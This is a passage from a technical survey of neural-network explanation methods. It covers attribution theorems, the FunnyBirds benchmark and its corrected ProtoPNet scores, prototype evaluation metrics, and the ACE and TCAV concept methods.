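| Gradient × Input | The same, with the number approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
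| LIME | Keep some features and set the rest to zero, with more weight on copies close to x₀ | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | The same, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Set one feature to zero at a time | Squared error on the drop in output |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes. A linear model has the same slope w everywhere, so gradient matching with added noise minimises E‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖². The best w is the average gradient, E[∇f(x₀ + ξ)], which is the SmoothGrad explanation. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the plain gradient. Scaling the input instead of adding noise introduces a factor of x₀ and gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

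This explains why the gradient methods fall into two groups. The gradient and SmoothGrad use small additive changes, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input rescale the input.

Some popular methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP, do not fit the formula. DeepLIFT and LRP can return different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so their results depend on more than f.

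### One function with two correct answers

Suppose a lender's model raises an applicant's score for savings up to one month's income, but not for savings beyond that. If savings equal x months' income, the score is f(x) = min(x, 1). An applicant has x = 2, and the baseline x′ is 0.

| Method | Formula for feature i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | 1 |
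| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ) | 1 |

The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope as savings increase from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. Occlusion subtracts the output at 0 from the output at 2, so it gives f(2) − f(0) = 1.

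Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to argue against plain gradients. They required a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The gradient breaks this rule because it gives savings an attribution of 0. But 0 is correct for a small change, since the score would stay the same if the applicant's savings fell from 2 to 1.9. If the applicant lost all the savings, the score would fall by 1, which is the attribution that Integrated Gradients and Occlusion give.

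SmoothGrad gives a value in between. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies have x below 1, where the slope is 1, so the value is about 0.16.

### The theorem

Han and colleagues turned this observation into a no free lunch theorem. They define the distance between the network and the class of simple models as

d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of ℓ(f, g, x),

where ℓ(f, g, x) is the loss at the input x. This is the worst error of the simple model whose worst error is smallest. The theorem states that if an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its error reaches at least d(f, G).

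The proof makes a new neighbourhood from the straight line between x₀ and the input where g* is most wrong. This neighbourhood contains the worst error of g*, which is at least as large as the worst error of the best model in G. The argument works for any kind of network, data or valid loss. It rules nothing out if the network itself belongs to G, because then d(f, G) = 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere.

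In the savings example, with x between 0 and 2 and absolute error as the loss, the best straight line is 0.5x + 0.25. It is wrong by 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2, so d(f, G) = 0.25. The gradient at x = 2 gives the line g(x) = 1, which is exact from 1 to 2 but wrong by 1 at x = 0.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The input where g* fails may be far from x₀, and if x₀ is a photograph, that input could be an image nobody would submit. The theorem also doesn't show that another method would succeed there, or that accuracy in one neighbourhood causes errors in another, since the proof never uses ε. One method could still be better than another for nearly every purpose users have.

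Han and colleagues showed in an experiment that the conflict arises with ordinary changes. They explained a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features that each method ranked least important. When they set them to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Occlusion had the same kind of advantage in LATEC on a metric that removes image patches.

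### The selection rule

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods that pass a test they call model recovery. If the network is simple enough to belong to G, the explanation should reproduce it. For continuous features, SmoothGrad, the gradient and C-LIME pass, as do Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input without the multiplication by the input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, so the user would have to design a new one from the general formula.

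This rule partly reflects a choice of units. Like AutoXAI's infidelity metric, the test favours attributions expressed as slopes over those expressed as contributions, although both can be correct. The rule also fits poorly with LATEC, which ranked Expected Gradients, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, first for faithfulness on images.

The case against on/off changes to continuous features is stronger. If f(x) = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both the input x = 2 and the baseline x = 0. Occlusion therefore gives x an attribution of 0, although the output rises and falls between the two points.

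Even where the rule works, it only narrows the list of methods. Han and colleagues leave the user to decide which neighbourhood within each group suits the context, and that is usually the harder decision.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The no free lunch theorem concerns an explanation that fails in another neighbourhood, but *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some attributions may not reveal how the model behaves even close to the input. The result covers complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is meant strictly here, so the attributions must add up exactly. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks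 easily meet.

Suppose someone sees only the attributions and must say whether slightly more savings would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering no when the truth is no. A person who ignores the attributions and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a specificity above 1 − sensitivity, which random guessing already achieves.

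Three models with one feature show how this can happen.

| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Integrated Gradients | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x(3 − x)/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for all three models. More savings would leave the first model's score unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's, so someone who took the attribution of 1 as advice to save more would be right only for the second.

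This is a worst-case result. The attributions guarantee nothing about nearby behaviour across the whole class of models, but they may still be useful for some trained networks. They also keep their original meaning, because in all three cases the score is 1 higher than at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, one can run the model at x = 2.1 to find out what slightly more savings would do. They found that repeated queries like this can do better than more complicated attribution methods.

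### Why simpler models are easier to explain

The plain gradient would tell the three models apart, but it has a similar weakness. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out more of the ways the model could label other inputs than the prediction alone does. If the user knows only that the model is differentiable, neither a gradient nor a counterfactual is informative. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and so are anchors, rules that describe a region where most cases get the same label. A finite number of explanations doesn't help either.

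The same methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, suppose the gradient is 0 and is known to change by at most 1 per unit of x. Moving the input by 0.1 can then change the output by no more than ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. Without that limit, the output could change by any amount over the same distance. Similar guarantees hold for SHAP on shallow trees and for counterfactuals when the output's rate of change is limited.

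The definition is strict, because an explanation that makes some behaviour much less likely without ruling it out still counts as uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data and accept that the problem may matter less when a developer is exploring data or debugging code. But the results suggest that a selection framework should check how smooth or complex a network is, as well as which layers it has.

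Curvature also affects how much methods disagree. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a 2025 paper, shows that for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and a form of sensitivity gives Gradient × Input plus a remainder. The bound on the remainder grows with the model's greatest curvature, so these methods can differ only slightly on a nearly linear model. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression.

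### Correlated features and changing data

Correlated features are hard to rank by importance even when the model is simple. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by computer in the language Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it orders every pair of features. If savings and income rise and fall together, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. This may not matter to a user who wants to understand one particular model, but it is a problem for a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the world.

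*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) answers Bilodeau and colleagues by proving that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups of features can succeed. *GRANITE* (2026) instead divides the data into regions where correlations and interactions between features have little influence, so that different methods give similar explanations within each region.

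The data may also change after someone has chosen an explanation. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, considers an explanation that is at most ε₀ less accurate than the true model on average, but at least δ less accurate in some region. If a share λ of the data moves into that region, the average gap in accuracy becomes at least λδ − ε₀. With δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.04. Li proposes combining a set of explanations instead of relying on one. However, Li judges explanations by how well they capture the true relationships in the data, which is a different aim from showing what a given network computes.

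### What a framework would need to know

The theorems rule out a framework that always recommends the same attribution method, or that ranks methods without regard to purpose, but not one that takes the purpose as an input. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues can show how this would work. Suppose a lender's score is the smaller of an income rating x₁ and a savings rating x₂, so f = min(x₁, x₂). An applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both baselines are 0.

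| Question | Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rating would raise the score if it rose slightly? | Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| How far would the score fall if one rating dropped to zero? | Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Which rating drives the score as both rise from zero in proportion? | Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| What does each rating add, on average over both orders of adding them? | Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

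Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring Integrated Gradients to Shapley values here seems somewhat subjective, but it is much less so once the applicant has asked a specific question. An applicant who wants a higher score should work on income, so a split of 0.5 each would be misleading. A single attribution for the pair of features, similar to those in *Sum-of-Parts*, would avoid the dispute over how to divide the credit but would not show the applicant which feature to improve.

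The framework would also have to choose the baseline, so a recommendation of "Integrated Gradients" alone would be incomplete. In the one-feature example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the results of Integrated Gradients and Occlusion from 1 to 0. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats such choices within a single method as a separate source of disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting every attribution with its assumptions, because every attribution method makes some.

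PnPXAI already makes part of this choice indirectly, because its tuning favours explanations that predict the effect of removing pixels. A framework that first identified the user's purpose, for instance through a question bank, could choose a tuning metric to suit it.

If the purpose is precise enough, the user may not need an attribution method. An applicant who asks what would happen if their savings halved can get an exact answer from one run of the model. Querying the model directly is less practical for a photograph with 50,000 pixels, or for a user who doesn't yet know what to ask. In those cases an attribution can help the user choose which changes to test by running the model.

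## FunnyBirds: scoring prototypes and heat maps on one scale

FunnyBirds is a 2023 benchmark that scores heat maps and prototypes on the same scale from 0 to 1. It uses computer-generated birds, so researchers can remove a beak or a tail and measure how much the network relied on it. The benchmark converts each explanation into importance scores for the bird's parts and compares these scores with the effect of removing each part. ProtoPNet was the only prototype method in the comparison, and one of its published scores was badly wrong.

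### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird from photographs. Its convolutional layers turn each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describe the patch in each cell with a list of at least 128 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network has ten for each species, or 2,000 in all, and compares each of them with all 49 cells. The similarity between a cell z and a prototype p is

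log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)],

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when they are identical. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 (our calculation).

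Each species' total is a weighted sum of the similarities. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the others. With those weights, these two prototypes alone would give the clay-coloured sparrow 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong classifications, pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes the patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so the user can look at a real image. The third adjusts the weights.

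Chen and colleagues stress that the network uses its comparisons with the prototypes to classify the bird. This is a good reason to expect faithful explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the pictures shown to the user reflect those comparisons accurately.

### Birds with removable parts

For the *FunnyBirds* benchmark, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, all of which fit the same body. The parts can be combined into 2,592 different birds, and the researchers picked 50 of these at random as species. They generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varied lighting, viewpoints and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

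FunnyBirds removes a part by drawing the bird again without it, instead of deleting pixels, which damages the image. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn bird is not a new kind of image for the network. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of those species count as correct during training.

Hesse and colleagues use two "interface functions" to put different types of explanation on one scale. One gives each part an importance score, and the other lists the parts that count as important. Each type of explanation needs its own version of both functions.

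| Explanation | Importance of a part | When the part counts as important |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Sum of the pixel values inside the part's outline, slightly enlarged | The sum exceeds a share t of the map's total |
| LIME | None | A share t of the part's pixels are marked important |
| ProtoPNet | Similarity times weight inside each prototype's bounding box, added up over the species' prototypes | The boxes cover a share t of the part's pixels |

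The benchmark chooses t automatically to balance finding all the important parts against marking too many. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients*, it tries values from 1% to 50%.

### Scoring completeness, correctness and contrastivity

Suppose an explanation marks a bird's beak and wings as important. For the preservation check, the program removes the eyes, feet and tail, and the explanation passes if the network still predicts the same species. For the deletion check, the program removes the beak and wings, and the explanation passes if the prediction changes. A third check compares the marked parts with the sets of parts that the researchers know identify the species. If the only such set is the beak and tail, the explanation includes one of the two parts and scores 0.5.

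An explanation that marked every part would do well on all three checks, so a fourth, distractibility, measures the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the explanation leaves unmarked. A part or object is unimportant if removing it lowers the species' score by less than 5%. The completeness score is the mean of distractibility and the average of the other three.

FunnyBirds measures correctness with one protocol, single deletion. The program removes each part in turn, records how far the score for the species falls, and compares the ranking of the parts by these drops with their ranking in the explanation. The numbers below are invented.

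| Part | Drop in score when removed | Importance in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 (1st) | 40 (1st) |
| Wings | 4 (2nd) | 20 (3rd) |
| Tail | 3 (3rd) | 25 (2nd) |
| Feet | 1 (4th) | 10 (4th) |
| Eyes | 0.5 (5th) | 5 (5th) |

The wings and tail have swapped places, so two of the ranks are wrong by 1. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9,

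where d is the difference between a part's two ranks and n is the number of parts. The single-deletion score is ½ + ½ρ = 0.95, which the benchmark averages over the test images. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores 0, and random orders average 0.5. Because only the order counts, the explanation would lose just as much if the true drops for the wings and tail were 4 and 3.99.

The true order is a simplification because parts that can replace each other may look unimportant, as in the ordinary deletion test. Hesse and colleagues accept this because most explanations also assign importance to each feature separately.

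Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different classes differ as they should. The program picks two other species, A and B, that each share two parts with the bird. If A shares the beak and tail and B shares the wings and feet, the explanation for A should give more importance to the beak and tail, and less to the wings and feet, than the explanation for B. Random explanations would pass about half the time.

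### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and method. They ran six methods on each of three networks, plus two methods that work only on transformers, and also tested four models with altered designs, including ProtoPNet. The table shows some of these, with ProtoPNet's scores as originally published.

| Model and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
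|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Transformer, Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet, as published | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50, LIME | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

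BagNet classifies small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it scores best because a heat map describes this kind of calculation well. But BagNet's explanations are built in, so its score doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

Of the methods tested on all three networks, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM's mean score fell from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the transformer, which fits LATEC's finding that CAM methods depend heavily on the network.

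Correctness was the weakest dimension. RISE scored highest, with 0.79 on the transformer, while Input×Gradient scored 0.51 on the same network, hardly better than a random order. Heat maps can therefore identify the parts that matter fairly well but still rank them poorly.

Small differences in the table may mean little. When Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time, the mean scores of the two methods they checked changed by up to 0.039.

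LIME's mean score is low because of how the benchmark converts its output. The benchmark treats the output as a map of important and unimportant pixels, which can't rank the parts, and gives LIME 0 for both correctness and contrastivity. But LIME calculates a coefficient for each region of the image, so a different conversion could have kept the ranking.

### The correction to ProtoPNet's scores

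ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to ρ = −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. An uninformative explanation would score about 0.5, so a score this low could have been a sign of an error in the calculation. Hesse and colleagues instead attributed it to ProtoPNet's poor localisation and to similarities that make little sense to people.

*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) questions the bounding boxes used in the original conversion, which draws a box around the region most similar to a prototype and fills it with the highest similarity. In one example the box covered almost the whole bird, so the eyes got an importance of 333 when they should have had 0. The paper replaces the boxes with similarity maps, which keep a separate value for each pixel, and adds up the maps of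 all the species' prototypes.

The original code was not yet public, so Opłatek and colleagues wrote their own version and trained their own networks. When Hesse and colleagues released their code, Opłatek's group found a serious error in it. They corrected it, repeated the comparison on the original network, and published the new results in an erratum.

| Score | As published, with boxes | Error fixed, with boxes | Error fixed, with similarity maps |
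|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient parts found | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion (correctness) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the three dimensions | 0.48 | 0.69 (our calculation) | 0.74 (our calculation) |

Fixing the error raised the single-deletion score from 0.24 to 0.75, and the similarity maps raised it to 0.83. Most of the improvement came from fixing the code, although the paper had originally credited the maps. Three completeness scores fell when the maps were used instead of the boxes, because the boxes had marked too many parts as important, which makes those checks easier to pass.

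A correctness of 0.83 is higher than any of the other 23 combinations scored, and 0.24 is lower than all of them except LIME's zeros. Both scores come from the same network with the same prototypes. ProtoPNet's contrastivity is still weak at 0.64. Among the methods tested on an ordinary ResNet-50, only RISE and LIME scored lower.

### What the common scale leaves out

The code error was an ordinary mistake, but the choice between boxes and maps will come up in any benchmark of this kind. The comparison is only as reliable as the method used to convert each explanation to the common scale, and a different conversion can change the ranking. Hesse and colleagues had warned that there may be no single correct way to write the interface functions, and that comparing explanation types "is not absolutely fair and should be done with caution".

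Opłatek and colleagues recommend similarity maps because they resemble the heat maps that the benchmark uses for other methods. This makes the comparison more even, but it also means that the benchmark scores ProtoPNet as a heat-map method. The training patches that the user sees beside the photograph don't affect the score.

Hesse and colleagues examined the training patches in a separate test. Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet highlighted in test images, only 510 touched the same kind of part as the matching prototype, such as a beak in both. 26.3% of the patches touched no part, and 18.5% covered four or five. Some of these failures may come from oversized boxes. These results are also compatible with the high correctness score, because the combined similarity maps can rank the parts well even if many of the individual matches make no sense to a person.

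FunnyBirds also includes a special test for a counterfactual method that explains the difference between two birds by swapping small regions between their images. When the birds differed in about four parts, the method made an average of nearly three swaps between mismatched parts, such as the region around an eye and part of a neck.

The comparison included no clustering method. FunnyBirds scores explanations of single predictions, while ACE's groups of fragments describe a whole class, so testing ACE would first require a way to calculate the importance of a part, such as the beak, in one image from those groups. The benchmark also leaves out compactness, because size is hard to compare across types of explanation.

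Researchers still use FunnyBirds to compare new heat-map methods, as in *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. This use is safer because the same conversion applies to every method.

### Whether a prototype has one meaning

Some questions about prototypes have no equivalent for a single heat map. A user who has learned that a prototype shows a beak will expect it to match beaks in other photographs. Purity measures how consistently a prototype's best-matching patches contain the same annotated part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) defines a stricter version for FunnyBirds, 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten best-matching patches. If some patches show only a beak, some a beak with eyes and the rest a wing, the score is 1/3.

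Purity is sensitive to technical settings. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports a purity of 0.46 for ProtoPNet on photographs of birds and 0.93 for PIPNet, a later network. The original PIPNet uses a 28 × 28 grid. With a 7 × 7 grid and most of the network frozen, PIPNet's purity was 0.34.

A prototype should also keep matching the same thing when the photograph changes slightly. Janusz and colleagues report results from a benchmark that tests this. The changes altered the similarity scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by 23.7% on average, moved the prototypes 13.5 places in the ranking of best matches, and cut the network's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. Their own network, ProtoQuant, limits the patches to a fixed vocabulary of learned codes, and its prototypes moved only 0.34 places.

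### Comparing three prototype networks

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) is the broadest comparison, with 22 metrics, 13 of them new, and four image datasets. It compares ProtoPNet with ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes, and with PIPNet, which uses each channel of the feature map as a prototype instead of storing prototypes. PIPNet also learns from pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, which encourages it to ignore changes in colour or brightness.

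| Network | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in use, birds | Active per photograph, birds | Active per photograph, NICO animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 3 |
| PIPNet | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 71 |

A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity for that photograph. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that PIPNet gives the most compact explanations, but this depends on the dataset. On NICO, which has only ten kinds of animal, PIPNet had far more active prototypes than the other two.

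ProtoPNet's figure of 1,348 also overstates how much a user must read. About 99.3% of its weights were practically zero, so each species' score depends on about 14 prototypes on average (our calculation). The figure for PIPNet is about the same. The number of prototypes that affect the prediction is therefore a better measure of the user's reading than the number that resemble something in the photograph.

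Other metrics in the study measure whether the prototypes differ from each other. If a bird's five best-matching prototypes all fall on its head, the user learns little from the last four. PIPNet did best here, with prototypes in clearly separate places, while ProtoPNet's tended to overlap. PIPNet's prototypes were also the most stable when the researchers added noise, blur and colour changes.

None of the three networks scored well on consistency, which is similar to purity but covers the whole test set. Most prototypes matched several different parts. In a dataset of animals labelled with attributes, Schlinge and colleagues could hardly guess which prototypes stood for a concept such as a zebra's stripes.

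They also tested the pictures separately from the prototypes. Enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity grid to the size of the photograph assumes that each cell still describes only the area beneath it, which may not be true after many layers. So they used a method that traces the similarity back through the network to the pixels, and checked it by adding noise outside the highlighted region and measuring how much the similarity changed. The results were mixed, and the pictures were most reliable for PIPNet. The similarity maps that improved ProtoPNet's score on FunnyBirds may therefore not be the best conversion either.

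### ProtoScore: whether the prototypes represent the data

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, designed mainly for time series. ProtoScore evaluates prototypes that are whole examples, such as a typical heartbeat recording. It scores a set of prototypes on nine metrics and averages the scores with equal weights.

One metric, input completeness, has no counterpart among heat-map metrics. ProtoScore groups the training data into clusters and calculates the fraction of clusters that have a prototype near the centre. If four of six clusters have one, the score is 4/6 = 0.67. A low score means the prototypes leave out some kinds of case.

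Other ProtoScore metrics share a name with a heat-map metric but measure something else. Correctness in ProtoScore is the share of cases that get the same prediction as their prototype, while on FunnyBirds it is the rank correlation between the importance assigned to each part and the effect of removing it. ProtoScore defines compactness as exp[−0.08(M − 1)], where M is the number of prototypes, so four prototypes score 0.79 and ten score 0.49. Monke and colleagues hoped that using established properties would allow comparisons with other types of explanation, but they acknowledge that the definitions differ too much for direct comparison.

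They tested two methods, MAP and MSP, on heartbeat recordings labelled normal or abnormal. Across five models each, MAP's average score ranged from 0.65 to 0.68 and MSP's from 0.56 to 0.64. One MSP model's average combined a perfect 1.00 for correctness with a 0 for input completeness, because none of its prototypes was close enough to the centre of a cluster. A doctor could trust that each of this model's prototypes gets the same prediction as the cases it represents, but not that it looks typical of them.

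Some of the metrics also depend on the scale of the network's internal representation. Confidence, for example, is exp(−D), where D is the average distance from a case to its nearest prototype, and contrastivity is the average distance between prototypes. If another network represented the same data with all distances halved, that MSP model's confidence would rise from 0.55 to 0.74 and its contrastivity would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 (our calculation from the published formulas), although the prototypes would be no better or worse. ProtoScore is therefore safer for comparing sets of prototypes within one network than for comparing networks.

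### Prototypes for tables

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that prototypes deserve more use on tabular data, where SHAP and similar methods dominate. They distinguish three things a user may want to check: which columns matter (feature importance), where the decision changes (counterfactuals), and whether the model relies on combinations of values that are common in the data (prototypes). A counterfactual can fail the last check by suggesting an unrealistic combination, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD.

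They propose measuring this with manifold coverage, which is how well the prototypes represent the populated regions of the data, and they criticise ProtoScore for emphasising class separation more. The criticism is only partly fair, since ProtoScore's input completeness score is a rough measure of coverage. But it is one of nine equally weighted scores, so a set of prototypes can miss every cluster and still get a respectable average.

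If prototypes are made from real records, showing a typical patient may reveal that patient's data. Column importances largely avoid this problem. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest artificial prototypes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. None of ProtoScore's nine metrics covers this risk, though a hospital might well reject a method because of it.

For tables with hundreds of columns, Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer prototypical parts to whole records. A part would combine a few value ranges. For example, a floor area of at least 250 m², a distance of at most 2 km from the centre and a construction date of 2020 or later together describe a luxury property. Existing metrics weren't designed for such parts, and no tabular benchmark has known correct ones. They therefore call for new metrics and for artificial datasets with the correct combinations built in. Few networks could currently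 be tested on these datasets, because most existing designs serve special purposes such as survival analysis or need people to define the concepts by hand.

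## ACE and SpRAy: how clustering explanations are built and tested

FunnyBirds left out clustering methods such as ACE, which groups fragments of photographs. SpRAy, another clustering method, groups whole heat maps, so a user can see whether a model reaches the same answer in several ways. Researchers have tested both, but mostly with experiments that have no equivalent for a single heat map.

### How ACE builds its groups

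In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They chose 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used 50 photographs from each.

ACE first divides every photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain objects or parts of objects, and the small ones textures and colours. This gives 7,250 segments for each class (our calculation). ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activity of a late layer. It counts two segments as similar if they produce similar activity.

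K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It works much like k-medoids, except that the centre of a cluster is an average rather than a real example. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drops clusters that have few members or come from only a few photographs. For example, if one photograph of a police van contains a lot of grass, the grass may form a cluster that has nothing to do with police vans. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments remain, so the groups the user sees are tidier than the class as a whole.

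### TCAV: scoring a group's influence

ACE ranks the remaining groups, which Ghorbani and colleagues call concepts, by their TCAV scores. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) for concepts that a user picks, such as stripes. The user collects some images of stripes and some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce in one layer, and the concept's vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the stripes. For each zebra photograph x, the program computes

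S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the layer's activity and h gives the zebra score for that activity. If S(x) is positive, a small move towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so 45 out of 50 gives 0.9.

The TCAV score measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, not by how much, because it counts only the sign of the effect. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets 1, while one that raises it a lot in 60% of them gets 0.6.

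A vector made from random images may also get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation with different random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem with a known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how far it had relied on the picture. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. When 50 people looked at heat maps for two of the networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, about chance. TCAV had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the two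 concepts in advance, whereas ACE has to find its own.

### Testing ACE's groups

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted each group to be coherent, meaningful to people and important to the network. To test coherence, they showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for groups that people had labelled by hand, compared with 17% for guessing. The result is impressive, although keeping only the 40 most central segments makes the test easier.

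In a second experiment, participants saw four segments from one group beside four random segments from the same class. They picked the real group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Evidently, people can agree that some images belong together even when they describe the images differently.

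The test of importance resembles the deletion test. Ghorbani and colleagues cut 1,000 new photographs into segments, assigned each segment to the nearest concept, and removed the concepts one at a time, most important first. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five to an empty image restored accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. They also removed and added concepts in random and reverse order for comparison.

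The researchers then scattered segments from the top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so patches of striped skin are often enough for it to output "zebra". ACE also showed that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for the class "basketball". The researchers checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48.

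Some of the groups ACE produced looked incoherent, although none of these ranked among the top five for any class. Others looked like duplicates. For example, ACE produced separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores.

### SpRAy and the horse photographs

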